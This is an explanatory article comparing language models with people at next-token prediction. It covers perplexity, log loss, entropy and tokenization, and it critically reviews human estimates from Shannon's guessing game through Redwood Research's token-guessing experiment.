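# Language models against people at next-token prediction, and what the gap between prediction and writing implies

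## Next-token prediction and how it is scored

A language model assigns a probability to each thing that could come next in a stretch of text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the idea to 1913, when the mathematician Andrei Markov classified 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants and computed how likely a vowel was, given the one or two letters before it. Claude Shannon applied the same kind of statistics to English word sequences in 1948, and a speech-recognition group at IBM later introduced the terms "language model" and "perplexity".

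Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next token in enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web. At every position in the training text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write with the same network, a program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

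### Tokens and the probability of a text

A language model reads and predicts text in units called tokens. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of common words, fragments of rarer words, digits and punctuation marks. A space usually belongs to the token after it, so "So long and thanks for" becomes "So", " long", " and", " thanks", " for". Some of the cuts look arbitrary. In an example from *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), the number 127 is one token and the number 677 is two. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

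Jurafsky and Martin use the same opening to illustrate a model's output. They limit the vocabulary to four tokens and give "all" a 0.44 probability of coming next, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, which sum to 1. A real model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, and most tokens get almost none.

The chain rule of probability turns these single steps into the probability of a whole text. For tokens t₁ to tₙ,

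P(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁ t₂) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Jurafsky and Martin work this through with a very simple model of questions that people put to a restaurant guide in Berkeley, one that looks back only a single word. The sentence "I want English food" gets 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031. The first factor is the chance that a question opens with "I", and the last is the chance that it ends after "food". Most of the improbability comes from one place, the step from "want" to "English". A large model makes the same multiplication, except that each factor takes account of everything that came before.

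### Log loss, perplexity and top-1 accuracy

Every further token makes the product smaller, so a raw probability says as much about the length of a text as about the quality of the predictor. Log loss removes the length by averaging:

L = −(1/n) × [log₂ P(t₁) + log₂ P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log₂ P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

Log loss is measured in bits per token. A true token that was given probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit, one given 1/4 has a loss of two, and one given 1/1000 has a loss of about ten. Language models are also trained to minimize log loss, usually called cross-entropy loss.

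Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale:

Perplexity = 2^L = P(t₁ … tₙ)^(−1/n)

Perplexity is easiest to read as a number of equally likely options. In a language with only the words "red", "blue" and "green", a predictor that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text. Jurafsky and Martin compare this predictor with one that gives "red" 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. On the text "red red red red blue", the second predictor's perplexity is 1.89. A predictor that was certain and right at every step would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value. One that gave a probability of zero to a token that appeared would have an infinite perplexity, however well it did elsewhere.

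Top-1 accuracy is much cruder. It takes the predictor's single most probable token at each position and counts how often that was the token that came next:

Top-1 accuracy = (positions where the best guess was right) / n

Top-1 accuracy ignores everything about the probabilities except which token ranks highest. This makes it useful for testing people as well as models. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* that a person can guess the next token but can't state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens. Researchers can therefore compute people's top-1 accuracy directly from their guesses, but have to estimate their perplexity indirectly.

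The two measures can disagree about which predictor is better. Take a text of four tokens and two predictors, A and B.

| Token | A's probability for it | A's loss (bits) | B's probability for it | B's loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.74 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.74 | 0.001 | 9.97 |
| Log loss | | 1.24 | | 2.61 |
| Perplexity | | 2.4 | | 6.1 |
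| Top-1 accuracy | | 2 of 4 | | 3 of 4 |

A guesses the first two tokens correctly. On each of the last two, it guesses wrong because it gives some other token a probability above 0.3, but it still gives the true token a substantial probability. B guesses the first three correctly and with confidence, then gives the true fourth token a probability close to zero. B has the higher top-1 accuracy, but A has much the lower perplexity, because B's loss on the fourth token alone is twice A's loss, in bits, on the whole text. If B had given the fourth token a probability of about 0.044, the two perplexities would have been equal, and B's accuracy would still have been three out of four.

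Among real models, perplexity and top-1 accuracy usually improve together, though at different rates. Shlegeris and colleagues scored three open models on held-out passages from the Pile, a large collection of English text. GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), had a perplexity of 29.3 and a top-1 accuracy of 48.3%. GPT-Neo-1.3B, about ten times larger, had 17.8 and 54.7%, and GPT-J-6B had 12.5 and 58.0%. Perplexity fell by more than half from the smallest model to the largest, while accuracy rose by less than ten percentage points. Much of the larger model's improvement is in how it distributes probability, which accuracy barely reflects. Perplexity is also noisier on a sample of this size. The smallest model's perplexity has a margin of 11 either way, while its accuracy has a margin of about one percentage point.

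### Entropy and calibration

No predictor can get its log loss down to zero on ordinary text, because writers make choices that the preceding words do not settle. The entropy of a set of possibilities measures how much uncertainty remains for someone who knows the true probabilities:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all the possible next tokens x. If the four probabilities after "So long and thanks for" were the true ones, the entropy at that point would be 1.75 bits. An ideal predictor would still lose 1.75 bits there on average, a perplexity of about 3.4, and its best guess would be wrong 56% of the time.

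The entropy of text is the average of this quantity per token over a very long stretch. The entropy is a lower limit on a predictor's expected log loss, and any excess is the predictor's own error. Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, so a measured loss gives only an upper limit on the entropy. If a model reaches 3.6 bits per token, the entropy is presumably no more than that, and it could be much less. Jurafsky and Martin add that the underlying theorem assumes that the source's statistics stay the same over time, which is not true of natural language, so even the lower limit is an approximation.

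Calibration concerns whether stated probabilities can be taken at face value. A predictor is calibrated if, for every value q,

P(the thing happens | the predictor gave it probability q) = q

so that things it gives 70% happen 70% of the time. Log loss is sensitive to this and top-1 accuracy is not. Suppose someone faces a long run of choices between two tokens and picks the right one 70% of the time. If he states 70% each time, he loses 0.88 bits per choice. If he states 99%, he loses 2.0 bits per choice, with exactly the same guesses. A person who predicts well but has no practice at putting numbers on his confidence will look much worse by perplexity than by accuracy.

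However, a model can be well calibrated and still be nearly useless if it ignores the context and gives every word its overall frequency in the language. Jurafsky and Martin report that such a model had a perplexity of 962 per word on text from the *Wall Street Journal*, compared with 109 for a model that used the two preceding words.

### Converting between characters, words and tokens

Older studies often had people guess letters, and they report bits per character. Newer ones report loss per token, and some papers in between give perplexity per word. The conversion rests on an observation in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019): the total information in a text is the same however one cuts it up. Hence

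bits per token = bits per character × characters per token

and perplexity per token is 2 to the power of the result. The same rule with characters per word gives perplexity per word, which comes out higher because the average word is longer than the average token. Many papers state the loss with natural logarithms, in units called nats, and dividing by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) turns those into bits.

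The number of characters per token depends on the tokenizer and the text. Figures in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) give one estimate, about five bytes per token. The correct answers in a well-known set of multiple-choice exam questions average 44.3 bytes. Schaeffer and Koyejo scored them with an untrained model that treats all of its roughly 39,000 tokens as equally likely, so each token adds log₂ 39,000, or about 15.3 bits. The average answer came to about 135 bits, which is nearly nine tokens. In English a byte is practically the same as a character, since Latin letters take one byte each, but scripts such as Khmer typically need three bytes per character, according to *Apples to Apples?* (2026).

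At five characters per token, a predictor with a loss of 1 bit per character has a loss of 5 bits per token, which is a perplexity of 32. At four characters per token, its perplexity would be 16. A modest error in the number of characters per token can double or halve the perplexity, so it is safer to compare old and new results in bits.

Even in bits, a comparison between people guessing letters and a model predicting tokens is only rough. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, though researchers commonly treat it as independent. If it were independent, untrained models would all score the same. On English web text, the untrained model with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scores best, and untrained models using two published tokenizers with equally large vocabularies differ by 0.88 bits per byte. The test does not show how much of such a difference remains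 after training.

### From predicting to writing

A base model, such as GPT-2, GPT-Neo or GPT-J, is a network trained only to predict text. When given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, depending on how a page containing that question would probably continue.

Post-training is any training that follows pretraining. Developers typically train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, then use reinforcement learning to make it favour the kind of response people prefer. The assistants most people know have been post-trained. This changes what the model tends to write, and its probabilities are no longer purely predictions of how a human text would continue.

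Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. After "So long and thanks for", the four-word model above would produce "all" 44% of the time and "that" 8% of the time. Always taking the most probable token instead gives generic and often repetitive text.

Before drawing the next word, the program can adjust the probabilities with a temperature, τ. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, the four words in the example are almost equally likely.

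Conditioning means taking something as given and asking what follows from it. With a language model that something is usually a prompt:

P(continuation | prompt) = P(prompt followed by continuation) / P(prompt)

Given the text "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:", a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin" once "Charles" has been added. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt as the supposition that a particular sequence of tokens exists in the world. On this view, the model's continuation reflects the circumstances most likely to have produced that sequence, which limits what a prompt can get from the model.

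People write more coherent text than GPT-2 does, but Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse at next-token prediction than quite small models, including GPT-2-large. This is surprising because the chain rule seems to tie prediction and writing closely together. A model with exactly the right probability for every next token would also have the right probability for every text, and its samples would be statistically indistinguishable from what people write. One would therefore expect a predictor that is closer to the right probabilities to write better too.

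## Estimates of how well people predict text

Comparing people with models by log loss requires the probabilities that people assign to the next token, but nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities at every position. Since 1951, researchers have therefore tried to estimate people's log loss indirectly. On a common scale, their estimates range from a perplexity of about 7 per token to several hundred. People sometimes quote two other figures, 12 per word and "1–2", but neither comes from a measurement of how people predict ordinary text.

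### Shannon's guessing game

*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (Shannon, 1951) made the problem manageable by splitting text into single characters. Without capitals and punctuation, English has only 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. By the chain rule, the probability of any longer piece of text is the product of the probabilities of its characters, each given the ones before it.

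In the simplest form of Shannon's game, the subject guesses the next letter of an unfamiliar passage, then learns the right answer before guessing the next one. One subject got 89 of 129 letters right, and most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables. To estimate entropy, Shannon had the subject keep guessing until each letter was right, and recorded the number of guesses. In a text of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times and the second 8 times, and only 8 symbols took more than five guesses.

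The list of guess numbers contains the same information as the text. Shannon explained this with an imaginary twin who thinks exactly as the subject does. If the first number is 1, the twin's first guess is the first letter. If the next number is 5, his fifth guess is the second letter. He can recover the whole passage this way. The numbers therefore have the same entropy as the text, and they are much easier to analyse because most of them are 1.

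For the main experiment Shannon took passages from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The subject could consult a dictionary, a list of common words and tables of letter frequencies. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, reproduces the counts from 100 trials in which the subject knew the preceding 100 letters:

| Guesses needed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
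|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 80 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, Shannon's bounds on the entropy H, in bits per letter, are

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The same guess counts can come from text with different entropies, so the formulas give an upper and a lower bound. Suppose a subject needs one guess for 80% of letters and two for the rest. If every letter is an 80/20 choice between two candidates, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter, which is the upper bound. If instead 60% of the letters are certain and the other 40% are even choices between two candidates, the subject gets half of that 40% on the first guess, and the entropy is only 0.4 bits, which is the lower bound. In general, the upper bound treats every letter as equally hard to predict, while the lower bound treats each letter as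 an even choice among one, two, three or more candidates. As Mahoney remarks, English fits neither description, so its true entropy lies somewhere between the bounds.

The counts in the table give bounds of 0.65 and 1.24. Shannon, who first smoothed his data to reduce sampling error, reported 0.6 and 1.3. With only 14 letters of context, the bounds were 1.2 and 2.1, so the longer context helped a great deal. More than half of the 1.24 comes from the thirteen letters that took four or more guesses, so the upper bound depends on how one treats them. Mahoney's smoothing, which he calls crude, raises it to 1.43.

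English web text typically has about 4.5 characters per token. At that length, 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character is 2.7 to 5.85 bits per token, or a perplexity of about 6.5 to 58. This conversion probably overstates how well people predict tokens, because tokens also include the capitals and punctuation that Shannon left out.

Shannon's upper bound holds for any guesser, since the twin could recover the text even from a bad guesser's numbers. He proved the lower bound only for an ideal predictor, who guesses letters in their true order of probability. A person who guesses in a worse order needs more guesses, which can push the calculated lower bound above the true entropy. Shannon's rough calculations suggested that the slack in the bound more than offset this error.

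Mahoney tried to find out where the true value usually falls between the bounds. He had a text-compression program play the game, because the program assigns a probability to every letter and he could therefore calculate its actual log loss as well as the bounds from its guesses. On the full text of Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, the bounds were 1.42 and 2.45 bits, and the program's loss was 2.06, a little over 60% of the way from the lower bound to the upper. On a short extract, its loss was 91% of the way. Mahoney expected the loss of a better predictor of English to be closer to the lower bound, and concluded that the entropy was probably 1.1 bits per character or less.

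### Betting on the next letter

A count of guesses leaves out how confident the guesser was. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, recovered that information by having subjects bet. The subject divides his capital among the 27 symbols. The stake on the symbol that comes next pays 27 for 1, and he loses the rest. If he starts with a capital of 1 and stakes a fraction bₖ on the symbol that turns out to be the k-th, his capital after n symbols is

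Sₙ = 27ⁿ × b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

−(1/n) Σ log₂ bₖ = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ

The left-hand side is the subject's log loss, with his stakes as the probabilities. A subject who spreads his money evenly breaks even and has a log loss of 4.75 bits per letter, while one who always has half his money on the right letter multiplies his capital by 13.5 each time and has a log loss of 1 bit. Betting also gives the subject a reason to be honest, because his capital grows fastest in the long run if he divides it in proportion to his best estimates of the true probabilities.

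Twelve subjects each spent about five hours betting on 75 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*. Their individual results ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per letter, according to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019). Pooling their predictions lowers the estimate to 1.25, the figure quoted in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996). Averaging the subjects' winnings instead gives 1.34, the figure in Tune's lecture slides, *Information Theory* (2013). In a separate experiment, two subjects bet on 220 letters from a psychology book, and their results were 1.26 and 1.30.

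On the same 75 letters, the best of the twelve scored 1.29 bits per letter and the worst 1.90, which convert to per-token perplexities of about 56 and 375. Mahoney thinks that betting overestimates the entropy because people bet too much on unlikely events, a habit that also makes insurance and lotteries popular.

### Larger samples

Ren and colleagues say that Shannon's only subject was his wife, Mary. Later repetitions of Shannon's game were nearly as small and gave higher figures. Jamison and Jamison (1968) tested two subjects and found upper bounds of 1.63 and 1.67 bits per letter. Moradi and colleagues (1998) used eight subjects and four books, and found upper bounds ranging from 1.62 to 3.00.

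Ren and colleagues had 683 people play the game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that pays people for small online tasks, and collected 172,954 predictions on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They had also tried Cover and King's method, but most workers quit partway through when they had to set odds on 27 symbols for every letter. In the guessing game, the share of letters people guessed on the first try rose from under 20% with no context to nearly 80% with about 100 letters. The lowest upper bound was 1.41 bits, with about 70 letters of context.

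Ren and colleagues had enough data to check what smaller experiments would have found. They repeatedly drew 100 sessions at random (each session was one person's attempt at one sentence) and estimated the upper bound from each draw. The estimates averaged 1.34, and 90% of them fell between 1.12 and 1.47. Draws of 1,000 sessions averaged 1.41 and varied much less. Small samples tend to make text look more predictable than it is because they miss some of the rare letters that take many guesses. Shannon's estimate of 1.3, from 100 trials, may be too low for this reason.

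Ren and colleagues prefer a figure of 1.22, from the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per letter. They reasoned that only the best performances should count because entropy measures how predictable a text can be. But choosing sessions by score favours easy sentences and lucky guesses as well as skilled guessers. The researchers also could not stop anyone from searching for the sentence online.

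| Estimate | Bits per letter | Perplexity per token, at 4.5 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, lower bound | 0.6 | 6.5 |
| Shannon, upper bound | 1.3 | 58 |
| Cover and King, twelve individuals | 1.29 to 1.90 | 56 to 375 |
| Cover and King, the twelve combined | 1.25 | 49 |
| Ren and colleagues, all sessions | 1.41 | 81 |
| Ren and colleagues, best 1,000 sessions | 1.22 | 45 |

### The entropy of English and the loss of human predictors

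All these studies used people's predictions to estimate the entropy of English. A person's prediction loss is a different quantity, because it includes both that entropy and the extra loss from the person's errors.

In an early write-up of their experiments, Shlegeris and his co-authors, most of whom worked at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, compared Shannon's range with their own higher estimate of human perplexity. Matthew Barnett objected that Shannon was trying to bound the loss of an ideal predictor. They agreed that this was Shannon's aim, but replied that he had used people's guesses in place of the ideal predictor's, so it was still fair to treat his figures as an estimate for people.

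That reply works much better for the upper bound of 1.3 than for the lower bound of 0.6. An experimenter could take the subject's guesses in order and use the table of counts to assign them the same probabilities at every letter, with 80% for her first guess, 7% for her second, and so on. Those predictions would have a loss equal to the upper bound. To reach the lower bound, she would have to know at every letter exactly which candidates were possible, and they would all have to be equally likely. The lower bound's perplexity of 7 is therefore not a realistic estimate of how well she predicted. If her loss fell at the same relative position between Shannon's bounds as the loss of Mahoney's program did between its own bounds, her perplexity would be between 25 and 47 per token, assuming she could state her confidence as accurately as a compression program.

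Cover and King's individual results come closer to measuring people directly, since the subjects chose the probabilities themselves. Mahoney's complaint that bettors overrate unlikely letters is not an objection here, because doing so makes someone a worse predictor by log loss, whatever its effect on an estimate of entropy. The combined figure of 1.25 is useful as an upper limit on the entropy, but it is better than any of the twelve subjects managed alone. Ren and colleagues' 1.22 also overstates what a typical person can do, because it describes a selection of the best performances, while 1.41 is nearer to what an ordinary worker could do with good calibration.

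Human guesses may no longer give the tightest limit on the entropy. Ren and colleagues cite a neural network that reached 1.08 bits per character on Wikipedia text reduced to the same 27 symbols. This result isn't directly comparable with their workers' results, because the texts differ and the network could look back several hundred characters.

### The claim that people have a perplexity of 12

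Omohundro (2020) gave a talk at a *Numenta Research Meeting* on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, soon after its release. One of his slides listed human perplexity as about 12 and GPT-3's as 20.5, which made the largest model of the time look clearly worse than people at prediction. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance* (Shen, Oualil and colleagues, 2017).

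Shen and colleagues trained 24 language models, from simple counts of three-word sequences to the neural networks of the day. They gave each model the first eight words of each of 400 newspaper sentences and had it complete them by always choosing the most probable next word. Then 288 people, who did not predict any words themselves, rated the completions, mixed with the original sentences, on a scale from 0 ("clearly unhuman") to 3 ("clearly human"). A model's score was the number of its sentences rated 3 divided by the number rated 0.

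The best model had a perplexity of 33.6 per word and a score of 3.51. The original sentences scored 7.95. Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the models' scores and perplexities and extended it to a score of 7.95, which corresponded to a perplexity of 12.

Shen and colleagues' figure of 12 is at most an estimate of how low a model's perplexity would have to be before its completions looked as human as newspaper sentences. It does not measure a person's perplexity, because the journalists who wrote the original sentences did not assign any probabilities, and someone can write a convincing sentence without being able to predict how a stranger's sentence will continue. Shen and colleagues presented 12 as a minimum standard for a perfect language model, although they labelled it "Human (estimated)" in their table of results.

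The figure of 12 is weak even as an estimate about models. The curve fits the 24 models well, but the human score is more than twice the highest score among them, and the data don't constrain a cubic that far out. The scores are also erratic among the better models. One with a perplexity of 35.9 scored 1.54, while another with a slightly worse 37.5 scored 2.60. Shlegeris and colleagues reject the figure mainly because of the long extrapolation. They also note that it comes from a different set of texts than GPT-3's 20.5, but consider this a small problem because GPT-2's scores on the two sets differed only slightly.

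Shen and colleagues found support in Shannon's lower bound of 0.648 bits per letter, which converts to a perplexity of 11.8 for a word of 5.5 letters. But the lower bound is a weaker guide to how well people predict text than Shannon's upper bound of 1.24 bits per letter, which converts to a perplexity of about 114.

### The human figure for LAMBADA

OpenAI published an even lower figure for human perplexity when it announced GPT-2 in 2019. Its table of results on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, listed human perplexity as "~1–2" and human accuracy as at least 95%. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 and an accuracy of 63%. GPT-3 later reached a perplexity of 3.0 without any examples of the task. OpenAI cited no source for the human perplexity, and Shlegeris and colleagues think it was probably an educated guess based on how the test was made.

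The perplexity figure is at least consistent with the accuracy beside it. A reader who always assigned 95% probability to their best guess, was right 95% of the time, and spread the remaining 5% evenly over 10,000 other words would have a perplexity of about 1.9. However, LAMBADA includes only passages whose last word people could guess after reading the whole passage, so high human accuracy was a condition for inclusion. In ordinary text, many words have several good alternatives, and a reader who has understood everything so far will still often guess wrong.

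## People against models at guessing the next word or token

The simplest comparisons between people and models measure top-1 accuracy, so a person has to give only one guess at a time. Models have mostly scored higher, but the margin depends heavily on whether people guess words or tokens.

### Guessing whole words

In 1997, Owens and colleagues compared eight people with an n-gram model, which predicts words from counts of short word sequences. According to Shlegeris and colleagues, the people guessed the missing word correctly 26% of the time. The participants could also see the words after the gap, so they would probably have done worse with only the preceding words.

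*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger test, based on the transcript of a half-hour story from the podcast *This American Life*. The researchers divided its roughly 5,100 words into six segments and recruited 50 people for each through Mechanical Turk. Participants saw at most the last ten words on the screen, typed a guess at the next one, and then saw the right answer before moving on. The five groups that started partway through listened to the earlier part of the story first. The researchers corrected spelling mistakes before scoring the guesses.

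The average participant guessed 28% of the words correctly, while someone who answered "the" every time would have scored 6%. About 600 of the words were much easier, with more than 70% of the participants guessing each one correctly. Given the same transcript, the largest version of GPT-2 ranked the correct word first 36% of the time.

Shlegeris and colleagues describe the 28% as the score of "an ensemble of 50 humans", which suggests that 50 people working together lost to GPT-2. It is actually the average score of individuals. Goldstein and colleagues also compared GPT-2 with each group's most common guess, and here the people did about as well as the model:

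| Share of all words | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's most common guess right | 27.6% | 9.2% | 36.8% |
| Group's most common guess wrong | 8.4% | 54.7% | 63.1% |

The groups' lead of 0.8 percentage points is only about 40 words, which could easily be chance.

Voting helps because everyone who guesses right gives the same word, while wrong guesses tend to be spread over many words. If 30% of a group guess the right word and the other 70% divide their guesses among a dozen alternatives, the average score on that word is 30%, but the group's most common guess is correct. GPT-2 learned from the writing of many people, so comparing it with a group makes some sense. But for comparing a single person with GPT-2, the relevant scores are 28% and 36%, respectively.

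Goldstein and colleagues, who wanted to know whether the brain processes language as these models do, emphasize how similar the guesses were. The group's most common guess and GPT-2's best guess were the same word 49.1% of the time. Since both were right on 27.6% of the words, they must have made the same mistake on another 21.5%. As GPT-2 received more of the story, the correlation between its probabilities and the share of people who guessed each word rose from 0.46 with two words of context to 0.79 with about 100, and then levelled off. This suggests that people were using their memory of the story as well as the ten words they could see.

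*Human predictions of spoken language are more accurate and better aligned* (Botch and Finn, 2024) reports the opposite result with the same version of GPT-2. One group of 150 people listened to a story from another podcast, *The Moth*, and another 150 read it one word at a time at the speed of speech. At intervals of at least ten words, both groups guessed the next word. Both were more accurate than GPT-2, although only the listeners' lead was statistically significant (p < 0.001, against p = 0.08 for the readers). The listeners also heard the speaker's intonation, which was not available to GPT-2.

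However, Botch and Finn chose content words according to GPT-2's accuracy and uncertainty, because they wanted to study moments when the model succeeded or failed. The words people were tested on were therefore not a representative sample, and the selection largely determined GPT-2's score in advance.

The choice of test words can change whether people or the model scores higher. In Goldstein and colleagues' data, the groups' most common guess was right on 77% of the words that GPT-2 got right and 14% of those it got wrong. On a test where GPT-2 got a quarter of the words right, the groups would score 30% to its 25%. If GPT-2 got half the words right, the groups would score 46% to its 50%. Botch and Finn's result therefore doesn't show that people are better than GPT-2 at predicting a story as a whole.

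### The Redwood guessing game

Shlegeris and colleagues wanted to compare people with models at the task the models were trained on, so they had people guess tokens in ordinary web text. They took passages from OpenWebText, a public imitation of the unpublished collection of web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. On a website built for the experiment, a player started on a random passage, entered the token that seemed most likely to come next, saw the true token, and then guessed the next one.

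Sixty people, paid $30 an hour, made a total of 18,530 guesses. Some were staff or advisers of Redwood Research, and the rest came from a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality. Players could not enter line breaks or other invisible tokens on the website, so the researchers excluded positions where a player could not have given the right answer.

The players were right 29% of the time. The 38 players who made at least 50 guesses did only slightly better, at 30%. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same text, and even GPT-Neo-125M scored higher than every player.

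These are the figures in the revised paper, which appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. The comparison with models changed twice between the first write-up and that version:

| Version | GPT-3's accuracy | Small model | Players who beat the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First write-up, 2022 | 49% | Fairseq-125M | One |
| First version of the paper, 2022 | 56% | GPT-3 Ada, about 350 million parameters | None |
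| Revised paper, 2024 | 56% | GPT-Neo-125M | None |

The one player who beat Fairseq-125M made only 70 guesses, which is too few to distinguish skill from luck. The rise in GPT-3's score is harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't explain it. GPT-3 is far ahead of the players with either score. But the rise of seven percentage points is larger than the difference between GPT-Neo-125M and the ten times larger GPT-Neo-1.3B on passages from the Pile, so the game is a poor guide to small differences.

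### Unfamiliar tokens

The most damaging objection is that the players did not know the tokenizer's vocabulary. A model has learned from billions of examples where the tokenizer splits words and numbers, while a player has to work it out during the game. Someone who correctly predicts 677 also has to know that it is two tokens and enter only the first. One person who tried the game reported making many mistakes over spaces and punctuation, and suggested scoring whole words instead. This would be easy, since the chain rule gives a model's probability for a whole word.

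During peer review, Fabien Roger recalculated the scores using only the positions where the true token was a complete word, which made up 62% of the data. The gap between people and models shrank considerably, and Roger concluded that the players' trouble with tokens was a big reason for their low scores.

The players can have gained only so much from this change. If they had missed every token that was not a complete word, their overall score of 29% would mean they got 47% of the complete words right (0.29 / 0.62). Their real score on complete words must have been lower, since some of their correct guesses were surely punctuation marks and word endings.

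The podcast experiment also suggests that much of the models' lead comes from testing on tokens rather than whole words. People scored about the same in both experiments, 28% on words and 29% on tokens. But the largest GPT-2 scored only 36% on the podcast, while GPT-Neo-1.3B, a model of similar size, scored 54.7% on tokens from the Pile. Some of that difference may come from the texts, but much of it probably comes from tokens that are easy for a model, such as the second half of a word whose first half it has just seen. On whole words, the gap between an individual and a model of this size may be closer to 8 percentage points than to 25.

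### Practice and the choice of players

Seven players made more than 500 guesses each and scored 26%, 26%, 27%, 28%, 31%, 31% and 32%. Shlegeris and colleagues take these scores as evidence that people don't improve quickly with practice. They say 500 guesses take about five hours, although elsewhere in the paper they mention one to two hours of practice.

The evidence on practice is weaker than it looks because each score averages all of a player's guesses. Someone who improved from 26% in the first half to 34% in the second would be listed at 30%. Even comparing the two halves would reveal little about one person, since chance alone often produces a difference of four points or more between two sets of 250 guesses. The seven scores do rule out any rapid rise to the models' level. They also vary about as much as chance would produce if all seven players were equally good.

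Five hours is very little practice. When people call a Go program superhuman, they are comparing it with professionals who were the most talented of a large population and have trained for years. Nobody has trained for years to predict tokens, and no tournament has identified the most talented predictors. The players in this experiment were probably better than average, and the researchers thought their own colleagues had tried hard, but none of the players was close to the level of a champion.

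Shlegeris and colleagues have no data on expert players, so they answer this objection with a judgement. In the first version of their paper, they thought that some people might consistently beat GPT-1, the predecessor of GPT-2, with enough practice. In the revised version, they thought that some might beat GPT-2-small or GPT-Neo-1.3B, but that even the best were still very unlikely to beat substantially larger models. The experiment therefore supports the claim that these models predict tokens better than intelligent people with a few hours' practice, but it is much weaker evidence about the limits of human ability. A related objection is that people have read far less than the models, which might help explain the models' advantage but doesn't cast doubt on it.

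### Overlap with the training data

OpenWebText consists of public web pages, some of which were probably in the models' training data. A model trained on a passage may have partly memorized it, which would give it an unfair advantage over a person reading it for the first time.

Shlegeris and colleagues could test whether memorization explained the lead of the GPT-Neo models and GPT-J, because these models were trained on the Pile, which is public. On passages held back from training, the models still guessed 48% to 58% of tokens correctly. The human players scored 29%, but on different passages, so the comparison is indirect. Still, if the models had been winning mainly by remembering, their accuracy should have fallen sharply on text they had not seen, and it did not. Roger concluded that overlap with the training data probably had only a small effect. The researchers could not repeat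 the check for GPT-2 because OpenAI never published its training data.

### What changed after peer review

Roger later said that the original results were "slightly overstated" and singled out the claim about GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters. His sentence about it contains an extra negative, but he appears to mean that he no longer considers GPT-2-small clearly better than people at next-token prediction. He remained confident that people are much worse at this than the smallest base models used in practice to generate text, such as StableLM-1.6B.

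The published paper is not entirely consistent on this point. Its discussion still describes people as worse than models the size of GPT-2-small, even at top-1 accuracy. Its abstract claims more cautiously that people are worse than "relatively small" models such as GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-2-large. The abstract is the better summary because so much of the gap came from unfamiliar tokens.

### Newer models and other kinds of text

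All of these contests used models from 2022 or earlier. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that models are now far more accurate than people at predicting the next word, but their evidence comes mainly from reading times, not a new guessing contest. People read predictable words faster, so the time they spend on a word indicates how much they expected it. In earlier studies, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. From around 2022, that relationship reversed. The most accurate models now give many words a higher probability than readers seem to.

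Reading times are only indirect evidence about accuracy, because a reader can slow down at a word that was still their best guess. Oh and Linzen also cite direct comparisons on texts where a passage appears twice. The models became almost certain of each word the second time, while people predicted the repeated words less accurately than the models did. That difference is real, but such texts favour a predictor with an exact record of what came before. Oh and Linzen call the data on the gap between people and models "very partial" and ask for new experiments.

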